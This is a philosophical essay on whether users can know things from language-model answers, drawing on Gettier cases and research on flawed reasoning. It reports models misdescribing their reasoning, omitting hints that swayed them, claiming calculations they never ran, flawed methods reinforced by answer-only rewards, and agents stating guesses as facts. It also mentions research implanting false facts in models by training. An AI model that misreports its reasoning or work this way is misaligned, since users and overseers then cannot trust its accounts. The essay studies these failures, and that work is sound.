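Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how wrong reasoning leads to right answers. They examined a small model's solutions with correct answers to problems from mathematics competitions and similar tests, and sorted 131 flaws into six types. In 22 cases, a wrong method gave the right answer by numerical coincidence. They illustrate this with the reduction of 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, which is an invalid method even though the answer is right. The same method wrongly reduces 12/24 to 1/4.

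Other types depend less on coincidence. A model may find that *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*. The most common flaw (34 cases) was dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero, which does no harm if *x* turns out to be 2. A model may also assume, correctly but without proof, that the triangle with the largest possible area is equilateral. Or it may test a rule on a few numbers and declare it true for all numbers. A pattern that holds for the first three cases often holds in general, so an answer reached this way is less of an accident than one reached by crossing out digits.

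The remaining 21 flaws are "miracle steps", where the solution jumps to the correct expression after steps that do not lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer, so they made it answer the problems without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of those with other flaws. They argue that the model had probably memorised some of the answers during training. This evidence is indirect, because 64 answers is a lot and they often included the correct one for the other problems too.

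If they are right, many miracle steps are like the recalled version of 17 × 6. The derivation is worthless, but the answer came from information about that problem, so a user who believes it is not relying on coincidence. A grader who sees only the written solution cannot tell this from a lucky guess, so studies that grade steps may count some recalled answers as products of bad reasoning.

Larger models make these mistakes too. The team chose 32 questions that the small model had sometimes answered correctly but never by sound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions were unusually likely to produce flawed solutions, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

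Training that rewards a model only for its final answer is part of the cause. This reinforces crossing out the sixes whenever it gives the right answer, just as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. When Mang and colleagues instead rewarded the small model for how well its whole solution met the problem's marking scheme, miracle steps fell by 71%.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

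Researchers usually test for unfaithful reasoning by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

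Young ran similar tests on twelve open models from nine developers, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

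Users may see a less complete explanation than these rates suggest, because many models produce a long private chain of thought and then a shorter answer. A keyword search in Young's data found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers.

Whether the answer is lucky depends on where the hint came from. If the hint is a reliable answer key, a model that copies it and then writes a different justification has misdescribed its reasons, but its answer is as trustworthy as the key. If the hint is the user's own hunch, the answer is only as trustworthy as that hunch. Suppose she guesses C, and the model switches to C and writes an argument for it. She takes this as independent support, though the model would have argued for B if she had said B. If C is correct, her belief is true and seemingly well supported, but it is true only because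 she guessed right. In Young's tests, models acknowledged hints like hers in only 53.9% of the cases where the hints changed their answers.

Models may be least likely to mention hints that lead them to correct answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The study covers only one model, but if the pattern is general, unfaithful reasoning is particularly common when the answer is correct and users have the least reason to look for it.

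*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A hint might, for example, draw the model's attention to an option that the written steps then establish. The explanation would be incomplete, but the steps would still have contributed to the answer. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint had no effect on the reasoning.

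Anthropic looked for such differences inside the model. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, matching the steps it wrote. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no sign of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead there. An invented calculation is unfaithful in the same way as the explanation about carrying the one, but the process behind it may be just a guess. If the guess is correct, the user is right about the cosine by luck, which was not the case with 95.

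A model can also mislead a user about the basis for its answer without giving any reasons. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave two models 171 exam questions that came with a clinical image, then removed the image or swapped it for one from another question, and accuracy did not change. A user who uploads a scan and gets the correct diagnosis would probably believe that the scan supported it, when the model may have used only the written case. Her belief in the diagnosis need not be lucky, because the written case may have been enough to reach it.

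### Faster programs, wrong explanations

Most of these studies test whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, instead compared how often a model's advice worked with how often its explanation was right. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received measurements, proposed an explanation of what was limiting performance, chose a change, and received the result.

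One task was compiler optimization, which means making a program run faster by changing how a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The model worked on ten small benchmark programs, for ten rounds each, and could choose from 12 changes, such as vectorization (processing several numbers at once). It received only indirect measurements of the hardware, such as the cache miss rate (how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory). The other task was hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting the settings used to train a neural network, in this case a small image classifier. The model could choose from 24 changes and received direct information about the network's errors and how stable its training was.

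Chacón Sartori scored each task in two ways. Action success is the share of changes that improved the outcome, regardless of the model's explanation. Explanation accuracy is the share of explanations that matched the later measurements. For example, if the model said that a lower learning rate would stabilise training, and the stability measurements then improved, the explanation counted as correct.

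| Task | Action success | Explanation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimization | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

In compiler optimization, the model's changes worked more often than its explanations were correct, and the reverse was true in tuning. If both scores cover the same rounds, at least 31% of the compiler rounds combined a successful change with a wrong explanation, which is at least 43% of the successful compiler changes. In tuning, at most 10% of rounds could have combined a successful change with a wrong explanation.

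On the program jacobi-2d, for example, the model recommended vectorization to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so the improvement probably came from something the experiment did not measure. In one round of tuning, by contrast, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a change of training method, but when it then limited the size of the updates to the network, the error on test images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

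Chacón Sartori suggests that the model falls back on general advice from its training when it cannot see what the hardware is doing. Programmers have written about compilers for decades, and much of their advice works even when the model explains it wrongly. In tuning, the measurements make the problem easy to diagnose, but the right remedy depends on how many settings interact.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3. Chacón Sartori also estimates that the accuracy scores are uncertain by 10 to 15 points, because a measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason or miss a mechanism that the model identified correctly. An appendix reports much lower action success in the compiler task. The average is 33.3% at the best of three settings for how many past rounds the model could see, which is hard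 to reconcile with the 72%.

The experiment also does not show that poor visibility caused the wrong explanations. Besides visibility, the tasks differ in the number of possible changes, in difficulty and in how much consistent advice exists about them, and Chacón Sartori did not vary what the model could see within either task. He claims only that the relation between success and explanation can reverse, not that it usually does. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the rate of mismatches from 50% to 20% but did not make the programs any faster.

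A user who followed the advice on jacobi-2d would believe that vectorization speeds up her program, which is true, and that it does so by reducing cache misses, which is false. Chacón Sartori calls the success lucky and compares it to a Gettier case, but the comparison fits poorly with the paper's account of why such advice works. If the model recommended vectorization because it generally helps programs of this kind, the user was wrong about why it helped hers but not especially lucky that it did. Her justification is a separate problem, since even at a 72% success rate, more than a quarter of the changes did not help.

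In the tuning example, she would understand what had gone wrong but have an ordinary false belief about how to fix it, so this would not be a Gettier case. Suppose instead that the model says vectorization will reduce cache misses, and they do fall, but only because another program on the machine has just finished. Her belief that they would fall is then true by luck, and the scoring would record the explanation as correct.

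## The view that the belief rests on a falsehood

The oldest explanation of Gettier cases is that the believer's reasoning relies on a falsehood, such as Smith's belief that Jones will get the job. Michael Clark proposed in 1963, the year of Gettier's paper, that a person knows something only if all of their grounds for believing it are true.

Clark's condition is too strict, as a variation on Gettier's other example shows. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Smith has good evidence for his false belief that Jones owns a Ford. From this belief he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith knows that the either/or claim is true because he is having an espresso with Brown in Barcelona. He could drop the belief about the Ford and still have all the evidence he needs. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, states the narrower condition that reasoning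 cannot give knowledge if it essentially involves a false conclusion, whether intermediate or final.

This condition explains how two people with equally good evidence can differ in what they know. Mary's friend Nogot tells her he owns a Ford and shows her the ownership certificate, and she has seen him drive it. She concludes that he owns a Ford, and therefore that one of her friends does. Normally she would know this. But suppose a lender has just repossessed Nogot's car, and another friend, Havit, happens to own a Ford. Mary's conclusion is still true, but she no longer knows it. The only step in her reasoning that has become false is her belief that Nogot owns a Ford.

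The user who asks a model about Obama and Johnston has much the same reason to believe the model's answer "Honolulu" as its answer "Portland". If Harman is right, some step in her reasoning must be true for Obama and false for Johnston.

### Which falsehood the user relies on

One candidate for the falsehood is "the model looked this up". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it. But a user who makes this mistake can still know the answer. If the model recalls "Honolulu" and she thinks it ran a search, she seems to know where Obama was born.

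Harman describes a man who thinks that barometers fall before rain because gravity increases, pulling down first the mercury and then the rain. When he sees the barometer fall, he can still know that rain is coming, because he also accepts a weaker explanation, that a falling barometer is normally associated with rain. He would not know it if the barometer were leaking mercury and the rain were a coincidence, because then even the weaker explanation would be wrong.

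The user can rely on a similarly weak explanation. Suppose a doctor tells you that you will get measles. Harman thinks you infer that doctors are usually right because they can recognise the symptoms, and that this ability will also explain why the doctor is right about you. Likewise, the user infers that the model is usually right because it usually has the information, and that this is why it is right now. Her inference is correct for Obama but not for Johnston. Her premise should be a little less specific than "the model recalled this", because she would know the answer just as well if the model had retrieved it from a document.

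The same premise is false when the model invents an article that happens to exist or guesses a birthday correctly. In the birthday case, the user probably holds the premise explicitly, because she told the model to answer only if it knew. In the article case, the premise can still be true of part of the reference. If the model recalled the journal's name but invented the article, the user can know that the journal exists without knowing that the article does.

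For answers with written reasoning, another candidate for the falsehood is "these steps establish the answer". A user who believes that 17 × 6 = 102 because of the model's steps relies on the claim that 7 × 6 = 48, so she does not know the answer, even if the model actually recalled the product. A user who skips the steps and trusts the model's track record relies only on the claim that the model reached the answer by some sound route. That claim is true if the model recalled the product and false if its errors cancelled out. Two people could therefore receive the same output and only one of them gain knowledge from it.

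Unfaithful reasoning, in which a model misdescribes how it reached an answer, doesn't always prevent the user from knowing that answer. If she wrongly thinks that the model carried the one when it added 36 and 59, she can still know that the total is 95, because her belief in the total doesn't depend on how the model added. But if she suggested option C and the model argued for C because of her hint, her confidence depends on the false premise that the model reached C independently.

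### Users who assume nothing

Many users probably never think about where an answer came from. They read "Portland" and believe it, so it is not obvious that they rely on any false premise.

Feldman (1974), in *An alleged defect in Gettier counter-examples*, constructed a case in which the belief does not rest on a falsehood. Smith has the same sort of evidence about Nogot as Mary had. He knows that someone in the office has claimed to own a Ford, has shown him a certificate, and has always been honest with him. From this he concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford, without first concluding that Nogot does. The conclusion is true, but only because someone other than Nogot owns one, and Smith still does not know it. The user could likewise conclude that Johnston was born in Portland from the fact that a source that has nearly always been right says so.

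Harman's theory of inference offers a reply. If high probability were enough to justify a belief, we could justifiably believe that each ticket in a large lottery will lose, even though one will win. Harman concludes that probability alone does not justify a belief, and that we form beliefs by accepting explanations of our evidence. On this theory, Smith must be supposing that the man showed him a certificate because the man owns a Ford, which is false. The user must be supposing that her source is right about Johnston for the same reason that it is usually right. If she is relying only on the fact that 19 out of 20 answers have been correct, she has good reason to bet that the answer is Portland, but not to believe it outright.

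This view is convincing for people who reason about their evidence, but less so for people who just believe what they see or read. Borges (2017), in *Inferential Knowledge and the Gettier Conjecture*, considers whether such people rely on tacit premises. A farmer who mistakes a dog for a sheep would be relying on "that is a sheep", and someone who reads the time from a stopped clock would be relying on "the clock is working". Under Borges's test, a belief depends on a premise if the person would not have held the belief without accepting the premise, and would not have been justified in the belief, or known it, without the premise as part of their evidence.

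A user who has never considered how models work fails the first half of this test. She believes "Portland" without having any belief about whether the model had information on Johnston. She would give up "Portland" if she learned that the model had no such information, but this does not mean she already believed that it did.

If every claim whose denial would make her give up the answer counts as a tacit premise, she has too many tacit premises. She might also give up "Honolulu" if she learned that models often give no sign when they lack information. "The model would have told me if it didn't know" would then be a false tacit premise, so she would not know where Obama was born either.

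Borges accepts that the farmer, unlike Gettier's Smith, does not explicitly deduce anything, and he ultimately does not rest his case on tacit premises. Instead, he classes the farmer's belief, and the one in Feldman's example, as justified true beliefs that are neither knowledge nor Gettier cases. This protects his claim that all Gettier cases involve an unknown premise, but only by narrowing the term "Gettier case". It doesn't explain why the trusting user fails to know where Johnston was born.

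### Harmless falsehoods

Other philosophers argue that a person can gain knowledge from a false premise. In an example from Ted Warfield (2005), a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52 people, but he surely knows he has enough handouts. Peter Klein (2008) imagines that he has an appointment on Monday and remembers his secretary telling him about it on Friday. The secretary actually told him on Thursday, but Klein thinks he would still know about the appointment.

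A model's derivation can contain the same kind of slip. Suppose a user asks whether 600 leaflets are enough for 17 schools with 26 pupils each. The model writes that 10 × 26 = 260 and 7 × 26 = 184, so there are 444 pupils and 600 leaflets are enough. In fact 7 × 26 is 182, so there are 442 pupils. The user's premise that there are 444 pupils is false, but the error is too small to affect her conclusion, which is true.

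Klein's explanation is that such a falsehood is close enough to the truth. "There are 444 pupils" entails the true claim that there are fewer than 600, and whatever justifies believing the false claim also justifies believing the true one. Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, argues instead that people in these cases know their conclusion despite the false premise, because they are also ready to accept a nearby truth that supports it.

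Montminy requires that the person know the nearby truth, and a case from Warfield shows why. Someone mistakes a toy in the yard for a dog and concludes that there is an animal there, which is true only because a squirrel is hidden in the yard. "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is true and follows from what he believes, but he obviously does not know that there is an animal. The same requirement excludes the guess about Johnston. It is true that the model either recalled the right city or guessed it, and the user would accept this if asked, but she does not know it.

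To tell harmless falsehoods from essential ones, Montminy asks whether the person would still be justified in the conclusion after learning that the premise was false. In one of his examples, a man's watch reads 2:58 when the time is 2:56, and he infers that he is not late for a meeting at seven. If he has reason to think that his watch is never far wrong, he can learn that it is not exactly 2:58 and still be confident that he is on time. Without that reason, Montminy says, he did not know that he was on time.

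This test is harder to pass with a model than with a watch. A wrong watch is usually off by a few minutes, but a wrong number from a model could be off by two or by two thousand. A user who learns only that 444 is wrong can still be sure she has enough leaflets if she notices that even 17 × 30 is only 510. If she cannot make such an estimate and has no reason to think the model's errors are small, then by Montminy's standard she does not know that she has enough. Klein is more lenient, because he thinks she can still know this if there is a line of reasoning through the nearby truth, even if she does not follow it.

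By the same test, the false step is essential for a user who relies on the working for 17 × 6. Once she learns that 7 × 6 is not 48, the steps give her no reason to believe that the answer is 102.

### Facts that would defeat the belief

Montminy's test depends on what would happen if the user learned a certain fact. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969) built the defeasibility theory of knowledge on this idea. It defines knowledge as justified true belief without a defeater, a fact that would remove the justification if the believer learned of it. The fact that the model invented the reference is a defeater for the user's belief that the article exists. This holds even if she has no opinion about where the reference came from, so the theory seems to cover such users as well as Feldman's Smith.

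But some facts would remove a person's justification only by misleading them. In Lehrer and Paxson's example, a teacher sees a student he knows well, Tom Grabit, hide a library book under his coat and leave. Unknown to the teacher, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. If the teacher learned only that she had said this, he would no longer be justified in blaming Tom. However, the mother is delusional and John does not exist, so her remark should not prevent the teacher from knowing who took the book.

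Lehrer and Paxson therefore count a fact as a defeater only if the believer is completely justified in thinking it false. The teacher has no evidence about what Tom's mother has or hasn't said, so her remark does not count. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which this restriction excludes a real defeater. John Lock remembers locking his front door in the morning. His wife has since come home, unlocked it and, unusually for her, locked it again when she left. He does not seem to know that the door is locked, but he has no evidence about whether she came home, so the restriction excludes the fact that she unlocked it.

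The restriction also brings back the problem of users who assume nothing. "The model invented this reference" now counts as a defeater only if the user is completely justified in believing that the model did not invent it. Her checks show that the model is usually right. To conclude that it did not invent this reference, she also needs some view about why it is usually right. The defeasibility theory was supposed to make that kind of premise unnecessary.

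Harman tries to combine the two approaches. He proposes that every inference includes the tacit conclusion that there is no undermining evidence the believer doesn't have. Any such evidence would then make one of the believer's conclusions false. But Harman admits that he cannot give a rule for which evidence undermines knowledge. In one version of the library story, the mother testifies at a hearing where nobody knows that she is lying, and her testimony undermines the witness's knowledge. In another, everyone there knows that she is a pathological liar, and her testimony does not undermine it.

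### When the warning is true but the reference is real

Suppose the model correctly recalls a well-known paper and the user believes that the paper exists. It may also be true that the model often invents references, and if the user learned this, she might no longer be justified in her belief. Like the remark by Tom's mother, this fact would make her doubt something for which she had a good source.

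The two cases also differ in that the mother's story is false and has no bearing on the teacher's eyesight, whereas the warning is true and concerns the source the user relies on. Lehrer and Paxson's restriction may not exclude the warning either, because her checks gave her good reason to think the model seldom invents anything. Their theory would then imply that she does not know the paper exists, although nothing went wrong when the model produced this reference.

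A defender of the theory could reply that a defeater is misleading if some further fact would restore the justification, as the fact that the model recalled this reference would. But further facts can restore the justification for lucky references as well. If the user learns that the model invented a reference and then finds the paper in a library catalogue, she is justified again in believing that it exists. The reply must therefore require the further fact to show that her original reason was good, without giving her a new one. The fact that the model recalled the paper meets this requirement because it shows that the model's track record was a sound guide in this case. The catalogue does not, because it gives her a new reason without improving the old one. With this restriction, the warning is misleading when the model recalled the reference, so the user knows that the paper exists.

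Harman would probably be less willing to say that the user knows. In another of his examples, Jill reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated, but everyone else has heard a false denial on national television. Harman thinks Jill does not know about the assassination, because she could not plausibly know simply by lacking evidence that everyone else has. Philosophers disagree about this case, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Warnings about invented references are also easy to come across, so a user who has missed them all is in much the same position as Jill, except that the warnings are true and the denial was false.

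## The view that the fact does not explain the answer

On this view, a lucky answer does not give the user knowledge because the fact that makes it true played no part in producing it. Johnston's birth in Portland had no effect on the model, which would have given the same answer if she had been born in Seattle. This explanation applies even to a user who reads "Portland" and believes it without a thought, and who may not be relying on any false premise.

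### A missing causal link

Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, applied this idea to Gettier's cases. In Gettier's own version of the Barcelona example, Smith has no idea where Brown is and picks the city at random. Smith's either/or belief is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but Brown's location has nothing to do with why Smith holds the belief. If Smith had based the belief on a letter Brown posted in Barcelona, he would know it was true. Goldman therefore requires an appropriate causal connection between the fact and the belief, for example through perception, memory or a chain of well-supported inferences.

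In another of his examples, a volcano erupts and someone removes all the lava. A century later, a man who has never heard of the eruption scatters lava to make it look as if there had been one. A traveller who sees this lava and concludes that the mountain once erupted has a true belief, but not knowledge. An invented reference is like the scattered lava. It looks just like a reference derived from a real article, and the article may exist, but the reference was not derived from it.

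Goldman's theory also covers what we learn from other people. Someone sees that something is true, comes to believe it and says it, and the hearer infers that the speaker believes it and is right. The answer "Honolulu" reaches the user through a longer causal chain. Obama's birth led to records and reports, people wrote texts based on them, and training on those texts adjusted the model's weights so that it gives this answer.

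Goldman requires more than an unbroken causal chain from the fact to the belief. The believer must also be right about the important links. Suppose a reporter sends in a true story, the newspaper prints it with a stray "not", and a reader overlooks the word. The fact did lead to the reader's belief, but Goldman denies that the reader knows it, because the reader is mistaken about how the story arrived. Few users could describe how a model is trained, and Goldman lets believers leave out details, but he admits that it is hard to say which links are important. If the difference between looking up an answer and recalling it is important, then a user who wrongly thinks the model looked up Obama's birthplace does not know where Obama was born, which seems too strict.

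A causal link can also form after the user acquires the belief. If she finds the invented article in a library, its existence becomes one of the causes of her belief, even though the belief already had enough support without it.

### Believing something because it is true

Later philosophers replaced causation with explanation. Alan Goldman (not Alvin Goldman) proposed in 1984 that a belief is knowledge when its truth features prominently in the best explanation of why the person holds it. Carrie Jenkins proposed in 2006 that the fact must be a good explanation of the belief for an outsider who does not know the details of the person's situation. *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* (Bogardus and Perrin, 2020) defends the view under the name explanationism. Its test is to list everything that helps to explain the belief, then remove whatever the explanation does not need.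 The belief is knowledge only if its truth is still on the list.

For example, a clock stops at 8:22 in the morning, and someone happens to look at it at 8:22 in the evening. It reads 8:22 because it was 8:22 when it stopped, not because it is 8:22 now. Similarly, we can explain the user's belief in "Portland" by the wording of her question, the model's tendencies and her trust in it, without mentioning where Johnston was born. But a full explanation of her belief in "Honolulu" has to mention that Obama was born there, because that is part of why the model gave that answer.

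This also gives Bogardus and Perrin a reply to Zagzebski. Her recipe requires a component of knowledge that a false belief could have, but nobody can believe something false because it is true. Bogardus and Perrin do not have to say that every justified belief is true, because their definition does not include justification in the usual sense.

### Facts that cannot cause anything

Goldman meant his theory only for empirical facts, and thought that justified true belief was enough for knowledge of non-empirical ones. The example of 17 × 6, in which two errors cancelled out, suggests that it is not enough. Requiring a causal link would not help, since numbers do not cause anything.

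Explanationism does not require a fact to cause a belief, but it needs an account of how a mathematical truth can explain one. Bogardus and Perrin think we grasp a simple truth such as 2 + 2 = 4 directly, and would have noticed if it were false. They think a sound argument then lets us see its conclusion, much as fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together lets us see the picture. They acknowledge that this direct grasp is hard to explain if everything is physical, but count that against physicalism.

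This account fits a user who checks each step of 36 + 59 herself. It also fits a user who trusts a model's recalled answer to 17 × 6, because the model learned that answer from multiplication tables that somebody once worked out. Its implications are less clear when the model adds 36 and 59 itself, since few people would say that the model grasps arithmetic directly.

Alan Goldman's approach is more promising here. In his example, an owl sits on top of a four-foot flagpole, a mouse is on the ground three feet from its base, and someone works out that they are five feet apart. Pythagoras's theorem explains why the distance is five feet. It also helps explain why the person believes this, because mathematicians accepted the theorem and passed it on. Similarly, the rules of addition explain why 36 + 59 is 95, and probably also why the model developed a method that gives 95, since most sums in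 its training data followed those rules. The rules cannot explain in this way why two slips produced 102. Bogardus and Perrin reject the approach because it leaves out the fact believed, which in the owl example is the distance.

### Is every true answer a mirage?

In an article for VentureBeat, the philosophers Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman argue that everything true we learn from a language model is a Gettier case. They compare users to Dharmottara's travellers, whom a mirage led to real water under a rock. A model extends patterns in text, and in their view this process has nothing to do with whether the result is justified or true. Evidence for a true answer probably exists somewhere in the training data, but it played no more role in producing the answer than the water did in producing the mirage. They argue that asking the model for its reasons does not help, because it will only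 imitate a justification.

The causal theory gives the same result for the travellers. Koka, in *Xuanzang & the Gettier Problem*, tells the same story about the Buddhist monk Xuanzang and points out that the hidden water did not cause him to think he saw water. But Obama's birth in Honolulu did help cause the answer "Honolulu" if the model learned it from texts that people wrote because he was born there. The mirage would have looked the same without the water, whereas if Obama had been born elsewhere, the texts would have been different, and so, presumably, would the answer.

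*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models have no access to the reasons for what they state, but calls them reliable transmitters of information that people have already reasoned about. People can also know things without access to the reasons. If Goldman once read in an encyclopedia that Lincoln was born in 1809, he still knows it even though he has forgotten where he learned it and can no longer give any evidence for it.

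Kallay and Gehrman also say that to trust a model, we would need to know whether and how each of its outputs is justified. That is a good reason to check important answers. But if Bogardus and Perrin are right, a user can know where Obama was born without being able to show that she knows it.

### What stored facts show

Whether the training text played a role in an answer is partly an empirical question. Cheang and colleagues describe how a model carries information about Obama from his name to the place where it produces the next word. A more direct test is to change the training text and see whether the answers change. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on models that researchers had trained on false facts, mostly versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These models used the false facts in their reasoning when asked about the facts' consequences or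 for rough numerical estimates.

This is evidence against the claim that the content of the training data plays no role. But training a model on a chosen fact probably influences it much more than a passing mention of an obscure person does, so the result does not show that any particular true answer was recalled. The result also shows that false text can shape answers just as true text can, so a fact explains a recalled answer only if it also explains the text.

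*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a different objection, that a causal source in the training data is not enough to make a model's internal states represent anything. But the causal theory requires a connection between the fact and the user's belief, and the states in between need not represent the fact. A geologist can learn from lava that a volcano erupted, even though the lava does not represent the eruption.

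Kallay and Gehrman's comparison therefore fits confabulations but not most recalled answers. The exceptions are answers that a model recalls accurately but that are right by luck. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that once training ends, changes in the world cannot affect a model's answers unless it has a live source, such as a search. Suppose a model learned that Lee was the mayor of a town, and Lee has since lost the office and won it back. This case is very like the stopped clock, because the model still says that she is the mayor, which is true again, but only her earlier term explains the answer.

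The luck can also lie in the text. Suppose thousands of websites repeat that a songwriter wrote a famous song in one night, because it makes a good story, and whoever started the story didn't know whether it was true. If the story happens to be true, a user who learns it from a model is right by luck, but so is anyone who learns it from the websites.

Koka describes a case that poses the opposite problem for the causal theory. Xuanzang sees a real lake, the only one in an area full of mirages. The lake causes his belief, so the theory implies that he knows there is water, although he could easily have been looking at a mirage. It would also imply that a model that recalled Johnston's birthplace knew it, even if the model would have invented one for almost any of her relatives.

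Bogardus and Perrin suggest that when there are enough fakes, the fakes become the real explanation of the belief. If a truck spills nails over a road, we can explain a flat tyre by the spill without mentioning the particular nail. Davies (2025), in *Consequences of Explanationism*, replies that one nail did puncture the tyre, however many others lay nearby. The reply seems right for the model too, since the answers it would have given about Johnston's relatives did not influence the one it gave.

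### A good guess about a real author

The facts explain some answers only in part. Suppose a researcher called Rossi has published for years on customer loyalty in shops. A user asks for a source on loyalty cards, and the model attaches Rossi's name to a title it has made up. Rossi has published an article with exactly that title, but it was not in the training data. The match was lucky, but the guess was sensible because Rossi writes about customer loyalty.

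This case is harder for Goldman than it looks. He does not require the fact to cause the belief, because otherwise nobody could know anything about the future. If a man says on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and then goes, his friend can know on Sunday that he will. The man's intention causes both the trip and the friend's belief. Similarly, Rossi's interest in customer loyalty led her to write the article and, through her earlier papers, led the model to invent the reference. So the article and the user's belief are causally connected through a common cause.

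Goldman can still deny that the user knows, since he also requires her to have the important links right and to have strong evidence. She probably gets a link wrong by believing that the model has some record of the article. If she realised that it was guessing from Rossi's earlier work, she would have the links right but only weak evidence for that exact title. However, the answer that she has a link wrong depends on a false premise, as Harman's does, so it is no better at dealing with users who assume nothing.

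Explanationism gives a simpler account of the case. Rossi's earlier papers explain why the model produced the reference, and the article's existence adds nothing to that explanation. The model would be just as likely to invent this title for a researcher with a similar record who had not written the article. The user therefore does not know that the article exists, but she can learn from the reference that Rossi works on customer loyalty, because that fact does explain why the model produced it.

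*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) has an example that we can divide in the same way. A model has information that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but no information about the outcome. It answers that they agreed to cut tariffs by 15%. If they did, the user can know that the talks took place, but she is right about the 15% by luck. Whether she knows that they reached an agreement is less clear, because one country's wish for an agreement helps to explain both the agreement and the model's guess.

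The same reasoning applies to people. A librarian who knows Rossi's work and correctly guesses an article's title does not know that the article exists until she checks. But a well-informed inference can be knowledge if the belief and the fact are connected strongly enough. Goldman remembers a fire in his fireplace last night and concludes that smoke came out of the chimney. The fire caused both the smoke and his belief, so the two are connected even though the smoke did not cause the belief. This connection is strong because fires reliably produce smoke. The librarian's is weaker because an interest in customer loyalty very rarely leads to one particular title.

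The two theories may disagree about very good guesses. Suppose 95% of people in Johnston's region are born in Portland because it has the only maternity hospital, and the model answers "Portland" for that reason. The hospital helps to explain both her birthplace and the answer, so Goldman might allow that a user who understood this knew where she was born. But Bogardus and Perrin think we can know only that a lottery ticket will probably lose, not that it will lose, because its losing does not help to explain our belief. By the same reasoning, the user could know only that Johnston was probably born in Portland.

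### How much explanation is enough

Gualtiero Piccinini objects to explanationism with a case like the children's game of telephone. One person says that the rat is on the vat, a second hears that the cat is on the mat and repeats it, and a third mishears this as the original message. Bogardus and Perrin (2023), in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*, reply that whether the third person knows where the rat is depends on how the errors arise. If the errors are random, the rat's position does not explain the third person's belief. If the two listeners always reverse each other's errors, as a photographic print reverses a negative, the third person does know. Between these cases, the closer the process is to random, the clearer it is that the third person does not know.

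Davies objects that this treats two questions as one: how likely the third person was to end up with the truth this time, and whether the errors would cancel on other occasions. The outcome may have been certain this time even though the errors would not usually cancel. This could happen with a language model if the software always picks the most likely token, which removes random choice from the model's answers.

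Suppose a website misprints a museum's founding year as 1875 instead of 1857, and the model learns the wrong year but accidentally swaps the digits back. Neither error has to be random, and the true year helped determine the answer. Explanationism then seems to imply that the user knows the year, though most people would say she was lucky. Bogardus and Perrin could require that the errors also cancel in other cases, but they would then rely on what could easily have happened, which they want to avoid.

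Bad reasoning causes a similar problem. In another of Davies's examples, a mother remembers that her son had yellow eyes and concludes that he was a demon. She thinks all demons have scurvy, so she concludes that he had it too. In the story, scurvy had turned his eyes yellow, so it explains her belief, but she hardly knows that he had it. In the same way, a patient's pneumonia may cause the symptoms that a user types in, and the model may reach "pneumonia" from them by an absurd argument. The pneumonia then explains the answer, but it is hard to accept that the user knows the patient has it.

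### When software treats a guess as an observation

Many models now work as agents, calling other programs (tools) and using the results to decide what to do next. A tool may query a database or another language model. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent software wrongly treats both kinds of result as observations. In one of their examples, a model acting as an expert tool suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The software records this as an observation, and the agent may then state it as a fact.

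They call it semantic laundering when a poorly supported statement gains higher standing by passing through a trusted interface, although nothing has added new observations or applied a validated rule. They describe this as an architectural form of the Gettier problem, because the statement's standing is unconnected to what makes it true. Unlike an ordinary Gettier case, they say, it is systematic rather than accidental.

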